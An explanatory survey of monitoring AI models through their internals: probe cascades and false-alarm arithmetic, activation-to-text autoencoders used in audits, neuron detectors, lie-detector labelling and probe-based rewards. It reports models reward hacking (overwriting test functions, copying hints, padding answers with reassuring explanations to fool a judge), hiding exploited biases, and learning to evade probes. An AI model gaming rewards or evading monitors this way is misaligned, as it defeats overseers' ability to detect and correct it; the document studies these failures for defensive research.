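A detector that does well on a few thousand test responses can still be of little use on real traffic, because the volume is very large and few responses are bad. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an Anthropic investigation into cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms.

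### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs, 100 of which are bad, with a probe that catches 90% of the bad ones. The probe raises 90 real alarms. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
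| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad and a detector catches 90% of the bad runs. In a million runs, a false positive rate of 1% means someone has to look through about 10,000 alarms to find the 90 real ones. At 0.01%, there are about 190 alarms, and a small team could read them all. Catching every bad run would matter much less, since it would add only ten real alarms. About half the alarms are real when the false positive rate equals the true positive rate times the share of runs that are bad, which in this example is 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.009%.

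Most probe results so far used thresholds that flag 1% of harmless text, or gave only an AUROC. False alarm rates near 0.01% are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless responses has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a researcher needs about 30,000 harmless runs with no alarms. These runs have to resemble the traffic the probe will monitor, and someone has to check that they are harmless.

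Longer runs are more likely to raise false alarms. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags a run if any token exceeds the threshold. If one harmless token in a million does so, and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 100,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of being flagged. In practice errors cluster, which lowers this figure, but a threshold with a very low false-alarm rate per token can still flag far too many harmless runs.

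### Probes as a first filter

One way to handle these error rates is to use a probe that needs little compute to select runs for a monitor that needs more. In the example, a probe that flags 1% of harmless runs sends 10,089 runs, about 1% of the traffic, to a second monitor, such as a language model that reviews transcripts. If this reviewer also catches 90% of bad runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, 81 bad runs and 100 harmless ones reach a person.

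The price is that the combination misses 19 bad runs, compared with 10 for the reviewer alone. A looser probe threshold recovers most of the difference:

| Setting of the probe | Runs the reviewer reads | Bad runs that reach a person | Harmless runs that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless runs | 10,089 | 81 | 100 |
| Catches 99%, flags 10% of harmless runs | 100,089 | 89 | 1,000 |

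A first stage can be this loose only because flagging a harmless run does no harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes this point about a system for catching harmful exchanges with a chatbot. If the first classifier refused every exchange it flagged, users would get far too many refusals. Because it only passes the exchange on to a second stage, it can flag a larger share of traffic and use a weaker model that needs less computation. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this two-stage design cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. The team then trained linear probes to cut it further, and found that combining probes with separate classifiers improved performance.

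In another study of multi-stage classifiers, Anthropic found that using a good probe as the first stage reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The cost figures were illustrative because Anthropic would not reveal details of its largest model. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. These systems guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. Detecting jailbreaks is easier than detecting misalignment in at least one respect, because the harmful request or answer appears in the text, so developers can produce as many labelled examples as they need.

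OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a cascade for the harder problem. It monitors OpenAI's internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents, with the aim that people can step in before an incident escalates. The stages are:

- Layer 0, activation probes
- Layer 1, a model that acts as reviewer
- Layer 2, an agent that investigates
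- Layer 3, an automated investigation
- A response by people

*Rogue AI agents*, a post on the LessWrong forum, says that the activation classifiers examine every token the model generates and escalate worrying signals. Only a detector that uses very little compute could do this. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe at one layer needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion.

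With so many layers, misses add up. If each of the four automated layers caught 90% of the bad runs that reached it, and their errors were independent, only 66 of 100 bad runs would reach a person. The early layers therefore have to catch nearly every bad run, even if they also pass on many false alarms for the later layers to filter out.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic, but someone had to notice them first, so they may be easier to detect than the average. Simulated attacks can cover cases that haven't happened yet, though models often behave differently when they suspect a test. Audits use the real traffic, but they are a weak way to find rare misses. In our example of a million runs, a probe that catches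 90% leaves ten bad runs unflagged, and an auditor who reads 10,000 unflagged runs at random has about a 10% chance of finding even one. Reading the runs that scored just below the threshold would probably find more. (A later section discusses OpenAI's policy on training models against these monitors.)

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Some misbehaviour is common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs when it tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is widespread and that probes can solve it. Its definition of reward hacking is also broad. Copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently seems a clear case, but the examples also include recognising an evaluation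 and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model can do without cheating.

The team computed the difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To find out what the direction represents, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test instead of in ordinary use. Another described a model that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by using a faint signal to hide the information it would need later.

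Neither text has much to do with the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something general, like gaming a measure. However, writing about a computer maker that cheats isn't cheating, so the direction may only respond to the topic. As with the indicator probes, ruling this out would require comparing honest and cheating runs on the same task.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models miss when they monitor written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. It also argues that having a second language model judge every output is slow and too expensive. The company hopes to use the probes to pause runs during a hack, and to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage hacking.

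When hacking is this common, the probe doesn't need to be nearly as accurate. If half of 1,000 runs contain a hack, a probe that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs raises 450 real alarms and 5 false ones. Finding a broken environment is easier still. If 60 of 100 runs on one task set off the probe and only 5 of 100 do so on similar tasks, the task is worth inspecting even if many of the individual alarms are wrong. The rare-event problem would return once developers fixed the environments and most of the hacking stopped.

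### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what someone built it to detect. In an audit, researchers examine one model closely before release or after an incident, often starting with a strange transcript and no clear idea of the cause. Lindsey notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. An auditor can also use far more computation on a transcript than a monitor can.

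Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool for this situation that Anthropic has used in its audits. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short text, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It consists of two language models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. One training step works like this:

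1. Run the model under study on some text and save the activation *h* of one token at a chosen layer.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted in place of one token's usual vector. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description. It produces a vector *ĥ*, its guess at the original activation.
4. Measure the error, which is the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.
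5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the error smaller, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

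This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which raises the fraction to about 0.3–0.4 and establishes a readable style. To check for a code, the team paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points, and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

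The team first used the tool in an audit on Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of this model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, starting well before the reply and before any plausible clue in the prompt. Four other transcripts showed the same pattern, each with the language of its reply. The team suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and later found such examples in the training data.

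In another case, the researchers had rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The team thinks the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and had then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also showed that the model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's.

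The descriptions can also reveal suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript as showing the model's awareness of a test if the description of any of them referred to one. For comparison, this measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 10 of 16 evaluations it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text.

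We can't check directly what the model believed, so the team tested the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. On all eleven evaluations rewritten to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were within the noise. The measure is useful for comparing evaluations, but its absolute level means little. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness less often than reading the text did. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure was probably responding to the topic rather than to awareness.

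One experiment tested whether a description captures something the model uses. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the model's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

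### False claims and cost

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The error rate is substantial and did not fall during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. But the team could establish this only for claims about the text, because those can be checked. It is an assumption that the same holds for claims about what the model believes. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add plausible inferences that the activation does not contain.

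Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been deliberately trained to be misaligned. Its training text described 52 invented biases of reward models, and it had learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. Auditing agents had to find the cause of its odd behavior. Agents using the method could do this without access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The method also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. But agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented paper describing the biases almost at once, and the method gave them no benefit. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network identified the biases of reward models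 as the cause, whereas descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

This tool uses too much compute to replace probes on live traffic. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens of text, and the team considers longer transcripts impractical. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

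### Single neurons as detectors

A model's neurons can be used without the labelled examples that probes need or the separate training run that both kinds of autoencoder need. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. For example, if the vector is (0, 1), the neuron adds (0, 2) when its activation is 2 and (0, −2) when its activation is −2.

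Researchers have mostly avoided working with single neurons because the same neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron fires on both a prompt about a password cracker and one about a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons do different things in different contexts, and a detector can work despite this if it can identify the context.

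In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. A developer with good labels therefore has little reason to switch. Neurons may be more useful for a new kind of harm, when a developer needs a monitor before anyone has collected examples. However, the test concerned the content of texts, and a neuron that recognises harmful text may be no help in detecting whether the model is lying.

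Activation signals may help more in audits. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

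### What activations add to the transcript

An auditor who reads a tool's persuasive description of a model's thoughts has usually also read the transcript. To know what the tool contributed, we have to compare it with a careful reading of the transcript alone.

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale with an automated pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt and has a model look for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then tries to explain each behaviour by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma made an error in code for generating random numbers, apparently because the parameter names misled it. The pipeline can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the error becomes less frequent.

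The measured results were then used to score predictions by Claude Opus 4.8. It saw a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the activations of the model under study. The three tools tested were a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none of them improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and the team's attempts to use the tools better didn't change it.

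The tools helped in some cases. In the random-number case, the natural language autoencoder's output said that the model was probably generating an integer between the minimum and the maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the output missed what mattered or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript usually showed anyway, but they almost never stated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

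I think this result differs from the successful audit of the corrupted Haiku model mostly because the cause was in a different place.

Activations are more useful when the transcript leaves out relevant information. In the Haiku audit, that information was in the model's training and did not appear in the conversation, whereas in CHIVE it was usually in the prompt, where the predictor could read it. The clearest example so far is a pair of model organisms that gave the same denial. The probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues could distinguish them, although they could not be told apart from their transcripts.

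Karvonen and colleagues note other differences between the exam and real audits. The behaviours in the exam were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly. Audits also tend to make claims about a model's beliefs, for example that it regarded getting around a permission as legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is another causal claim. The team therefore treats causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and recommends testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. It also suggests that audit reports separate what a reader can see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

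A simple program can detect reward hacking about as well as a probe. In a small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a faulty checker, which also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model didn't exploit the fault until the prompt supplied this wrong answer as a hint. Within about five training steps of that change, it had stopped calculating and was copying the hint every time. A probe detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected all of them, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe reached only 0.565 before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful.

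The researcher then made the checker require several lines of working, to try to produce a hack that was harder to detect. The model could have invented the working and copied the answer, but it learned to calculate properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one tiny model and one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about the agents that Goodfire studied. But it illustrates that a probe with a near-perfect AUROC must be compared with the simplest check on the output before it can be called useful.

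### Evidence that persuades other people

Even if activations reveal signs of misalignment that the transcript does not, a developer may have to convince others that the problem is real. Withdrawing a model or delaying a release is expensive, and the people who decide whether to do so are often not interpretability researchers. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade them.

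The essay describes a hypothetical tool that accurately reports what a model expects to happen. The tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. According to the essay, people probably would not take drastic measures on this basis, however well theory and experiments supported the tool. The same goes for a deception probe that fires more when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. To justify a strong response, the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

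This is a prediction about people, and better communication or a long record of correct alarms could prove it wrong. The essay also says that mixed evidence might be enough, if a tool could read a model's reasoning and the malicious parts of that reasoning predicted what the model did. Present tools are far from this standard. In the rare-event example, even a probe with a false positive rate of 0.01% raised more false alarms than correct ones.

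Redwood Research still sees several uses for internals. One is to lead investigators to behavioural evidence, such as an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. The search must not be too aggressive, because enough effort can make almost any model look misaligned. In the language-switching case, descriptions of activations similarly led investigators to the faulty training examples, which were evidence that anyone could read.

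A model's internals can also help interpret known behaviour. If a model has sabotaged research, they might help show whether it did so on purpose, though the essay would give this evidence only minor or moderate weight. Staff who trust a detector can take easy precautions even if they can't persuade the company to stop using the model. Researchers can use a detector to compare methods of removing misalignment, or even train models against it if it is robust enough.

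A company could commit in advance to act on a certain reading, perhaps through a contract, so that it would not have to debate whether to act after an alarm. The parties would have to agree on a threshold and an error rate. With 100 false alarms in every million runs, a single alarm could not be enough to trigger action.

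## Internal signals that label data or supply a reward

The monitors in OpenAI's cascade alert people without changing the model. Developers can also use internal signals during training to stop misbehaviour from developing. The danger is circumvention, where training lowers the detector's score but the behaviour remains. This risk depends partly on how directly the signal acts on the model's weights.

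### Five uses of an internal signal

From the least direct to the most direct, the main uses are:

1. **Watching checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The developer measures the signal in each copy and investigates if it changes.
2. **Choosing or labelling data.** The signal helps decide which examples the model trains on, or which of two answers counts as better.
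3. **Scoring outputs for a reward.** The model writes an answer in reinforcement learning, and the probe's score becomes part of the reward.
4. **Sending gradients through the probe.** The training program calculates how each weight affects the probe's score and adjusts the weights to lower it.
5. **Editing activations.** The training program changes the activations themselves while the model learns, for example by adding a direction to them.

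To see why the third and fourth uses differ, suppose a developer wants to minimise the average probe score of the texts a model writes. If the model writes text *t* with probability *p*(*t*), and the probe gives that text the score *s*(*t*), the average penalty is

sum over all texts of *p*(*t*) × *s*(*t*)

Both factors depend on the model's weights, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms:

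sum of *s*(*t*) × gradient of *p*(*t*) + sum of *p*(*t*) × gradient of *s*(*t*)

The first term changes which texts the model produces, while the second changes the activations for a given text and therefore its score. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive the same two terms for a more general penalty that sums the scores at every token.

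For example, suppose the model lies half the time, and the probe gives lies a score of 3 and honest answers a score of 1. Two different changes lower the average penalty by the same amount:

| Change | Share of lies | Score of a lie | Score of an honest answer | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| The model lies less often | 40% | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The same lies get a lower score | 50% | 2.6 | 1 | 1.8 |

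A developer who saw only the average penalty could not tell the last two rows apart. The five uses differ in which of the two terms they keep:

| Use | Changes which texts the model writes | Changes the activations for a given text |
|---|---|---|
| Watching checkpoints | No | No |
| Choosing or labelling data | Indirectly, through the training examples | No |
| Scoring outputs for a reward | Yes | No |
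| Sending gradients through the probe | Yes | Yes |
| Editing activations | No penalty, so neither term applies | No penalty, so neither term applies |

The table describes what each method asks for, and training can have side effects. Any change to the weights may alter the activations, even when the gradient doesn't aim at them. (The next section covers training with gradients through the probe.)

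### Frozen probes and frozen readers

A developer who uses a probe's score as a reward has to choose which model's activations to score. Even if the probe's weights are frozen, the activations can come from the model being trained. Suppose the score is the first coordinate of the activation, and a certain lie has the activation (3, 1) before training. If training moves that activation to (1, 1), the score falls from 3 to 1, although neither the probe nor the text has changed.

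A frozen reader is a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The developer runs each new text through this copy and applies the probe to the copy's activations. The lie in the example keeps its score of 3 however much the trained model changes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen reader to train a model that writes practice tasks. The reward depends only on the text of the task, so the model can't raise it by shifting its own activations.

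Blocking the gradient through the probe removes the second term from each update, but it does not give the same guarantee, because the update still changes the weights and the next score comes from the changed model.

A frozen reader requires a second model to process every text, and it can't detect an intention that the model being trained acquires during training unless the intention shows in the text. A probe on the current model could in principle detect the intention, but its readings can change during training.

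### Watching for drift during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training loss is a poor guide to it, and testing the behaviour of every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the model's activations instead.

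They began with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, combined each prompt with 30 questions, and computed the difference-of-means direction. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction since the start.

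This gave seven numbers per checkpoint. The team fitted a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from these numbers, using earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had also measured behaviour. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted share is above 6%.

The team tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three datasets that were not used to fit the monitor. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. A monitor that used the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. One that used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 37%, so the choice of directions matters.

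Harmless fine-tuning can also move the activations a long way. As a control, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, the harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. The monitor's false alarm rate was still only 0.9% across the four models, because it uses the pattern across the seven traits as well as the amount of drift.

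However, the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the measured behaviour crossed the 6% line in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to run the expensive behavioural tests.

The monitor also needs recalibrating when the training method or the model changes. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On runs that trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. One version fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

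The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this. The failure is not surprising, since the monitor measures change from a starting point presumed safe, but it is a serious gap for an auditor who receives a model of unknown history.

The monitor's readings did not affect training, so the models were under no pressure to evade it. That would change if a developer repeated a run with different settings until the monitor flagged nothing, because this would select for runs whose misalignment the monitor misses.

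### Filtering the training data

Developers can also use an internal signal to choose training examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter for preference data that removes or gives less weight to pairs where an unwanted concept largely explains why one answer was preferred. For instance, if users preferred an answer mainly because it flattered them, the developer might drop that pair.

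Filtering works only if individual examples show the concept. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during preference learning. A language model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had picked out made the model only slightly less sycophantic.

The suspected cause is how OLMo's developers built the data. In most pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected one, and the large model is over ten times as sycophantic. Training on many such pairs may make the model more like the large Qwen model in every respect, including traits that aren't visible in any single pair.

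### Labelling preferences with a lie detector

A developer can also use a probe to decide which examples need careful labelling, rather than which to remove. Preference learning can teach a model to deceive if labellers sometimes prefer a convincing lie to the truth. Expert labellers would make fewer such mistakes, but having them check every answer would cost too much. SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors) sends them only the answers that a probe flags as possible lies.

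*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests this on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an activist asks whether a planned protest is in good shape. According to the system prompt, the company targeted by the protest has obtained the activist's personal data. The truthful answer mentions the leak, while the deceptive one praises the planning and omits the leak.

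The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fit a linear probe on labelled truthful and deceptive answers, using the last token of each answer at the model's middle layer.
2. Set the threshold so that the probe catches a chosen share of the lies, between 60% and 99%.
3. Apply the probe to both answers in each pair. Send flagged answers to an expensive, reliable labeller and the rest to a cheap one.
4. Use the labellers' scores to decide which answer in each pair counts as better.
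5. Fine-tune the model on the better answers.
6. Train a reward model on the preferences.
7. Train the model by reinforcement learning with this reward model, adjusting the KL penalty to keep the divergence close to 0.15.

The team simulated the labellers with fixed scores. A truthful answer gets 1, a flagged lie gets −1, and a lie that the probe misses gets 2, because the cheap labeller finds it more appealing than the truth. The chance that the lie wins is

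e^(score of the lie) / (e^(score of the lie) + e^(score of the truth))

which is about 12% for a flagged lie and 73% for a missed one. If the probe catches 60% of lies, the lie wins in about 36% of all pairs. If it catches 99%, the lie wins in about 13%.

The probe has no direct role in steps 5 to 7, so the model is not directly rewarded for a low probe score. But it may still learn to tell lies that the probe would miss, because these are usually the preferred responses in the training data and the reward model can learn to favour them. The team therefore expected model size to have hard-to-predict effects on the outcome. Larger models give better probes, but larger reward models could also learn more accurately which lies the probe misses.

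In the Llama family, larger models showed less undetected deception, meaning a smaller share of the trained model's answers were deceptive and not flagged by the probe. With a true positive rate of 99% during labelling, this share fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The trend was robust when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, even without the largest model, which the team trained only once. At lower rates, the evidence for the trend was weak.

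The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 at every model size, so better probes alone don't explain the improvement. In a regression analysis, two factors contributed about equally to undetected deception in most of the experiments. One was how strongly the reward model preferred lies that the probe had missed. The other was how often the model already gave undetected deceptive answers after step 5. Larger models gave such answers less often. The method reduces deception but doesn't come close to eliminating it, since 14% is still about one answer in seven.

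The main practical problem is false positives, whose rate depends heavily on the probe's training data. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports 3.7% for a probe trained on MASK, the honesty benchmark, and 14% for one trained on simple true and false facts. For every 10,000 honest answers, experts would review 370 or 1,400 unnecessarily, instead of 30. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% when the probe was trained on MASK, which removes most of the savings in expert review.

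The same problem can arise when the probe's training answers come from different models than the answers it labels. After training mostly on other models' answers, the probe flagged more than half of Llama 8B's truthful answers at high true positive rates. Training it on the model's own answers lowered this false positive rate.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper variant, uses no expert labeller and penalizes every flagged answer, truthful or not. When the probe caught at least 90% of lies, this variant led to about as much undetected deception as the full procedure, even with a MASK probe that flagged about half of the truthful answers from Llama 8B.

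The experiments don't show whether SOLiD would work for lies that a reader couldn't spot. In DolusChat, the conversation always contains the information needed to identify the lie, and the team expects monitors that read the text to do better than probes on this dataset. Every comparison also paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas ordinary preference data contain many pairs in which both answers are honest or both are flawed.

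### Rewards from a frozen reader

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). Checking a long answer properly requires a capable model with web search, which is too expensive to repeat for every answer in training. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited number of claims and corrections, and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma-3-12B's activations.

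Training then works like this:

1. The model answers a question that calls for many facts.
2. One probe finds the pieces of text that make checkable claims, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When the second probe fires, the model gets the claim back in a separate context and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. A frozen reader processes the model's response. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
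5. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for readability and for staying on topic, so a response that satisfies the probe but makes no sense earns little.

Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from a change in the model. If the original model made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down as follows:

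| Source of the reduction | Fewer false claims | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of that answer | 35 | 55 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual errors | 13 | 42 |

Without the probes, the trained model would keep only the first 10 points. The other 48 require the probes to monitor each answer as the model writes it, and the headline figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. Much of the 35-point effect doesn't require the training. Inserting corrections by the original model already gave an in-context reduction of 24.9%, according to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work.

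The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time, so their general quality had hardly changed. However, Gemini also judged the final results. If it makes systematic errors, the probes may have learned them, and the evaluation would not reveal this.

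Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the model could learn the desired behaviour more easily than it could evade the probes, but they accept that more training might change this. A frozen reader rules out only one form of evasion, because the model can still produce texts that score well for the wrong reasons. For example, when Fel and colleagues used a frozen reader to discourage harmful answers, the model produced lengthy moralising or repeated refusals after long training, and the probe scored these as harmless.

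### Penalties that depend on the current model

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda study the case without a frozen reader, which they consider more realistic for large-scale training. They train the small model Qwen3-4B in three environments where reward hacking appears without prompting. In the coding environment, the model can overwrite the function that tests its program. In the medical environment, it can agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the third it can pad a biography with invented facts.

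The team first subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a frozen probe on the current model's activations, fitted on data from other tasks, and the other was a large language model that judged the text. Neither worked well in the coding environment, where most runs still ended in reward hacking and the models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

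Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to evade a probe, which match the two changes in the penalty example. In semantic evasion, the model writes texts that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the model's activations for a given text change so that the probe gives it a lower score. They measured representation evasion by using the probe to score the same texts from the trained model's activations and from the original model's.

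Semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty. Representation evasion followed once reward hacking was already common, even though no gradient passed through the probe to change the activations directly. One possible explanation is that responses with low probe scores come from particular internal states, and rewarding the responses also strengthens those states.

The judge had different weaknesses and was more likely to miss a hack that came with a reassuring explanation or printed test results. When the judge supplied the penalty, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs, and three other judges not used in training did 30–34% worse on the same responses, so the judges' errors were far from independent.

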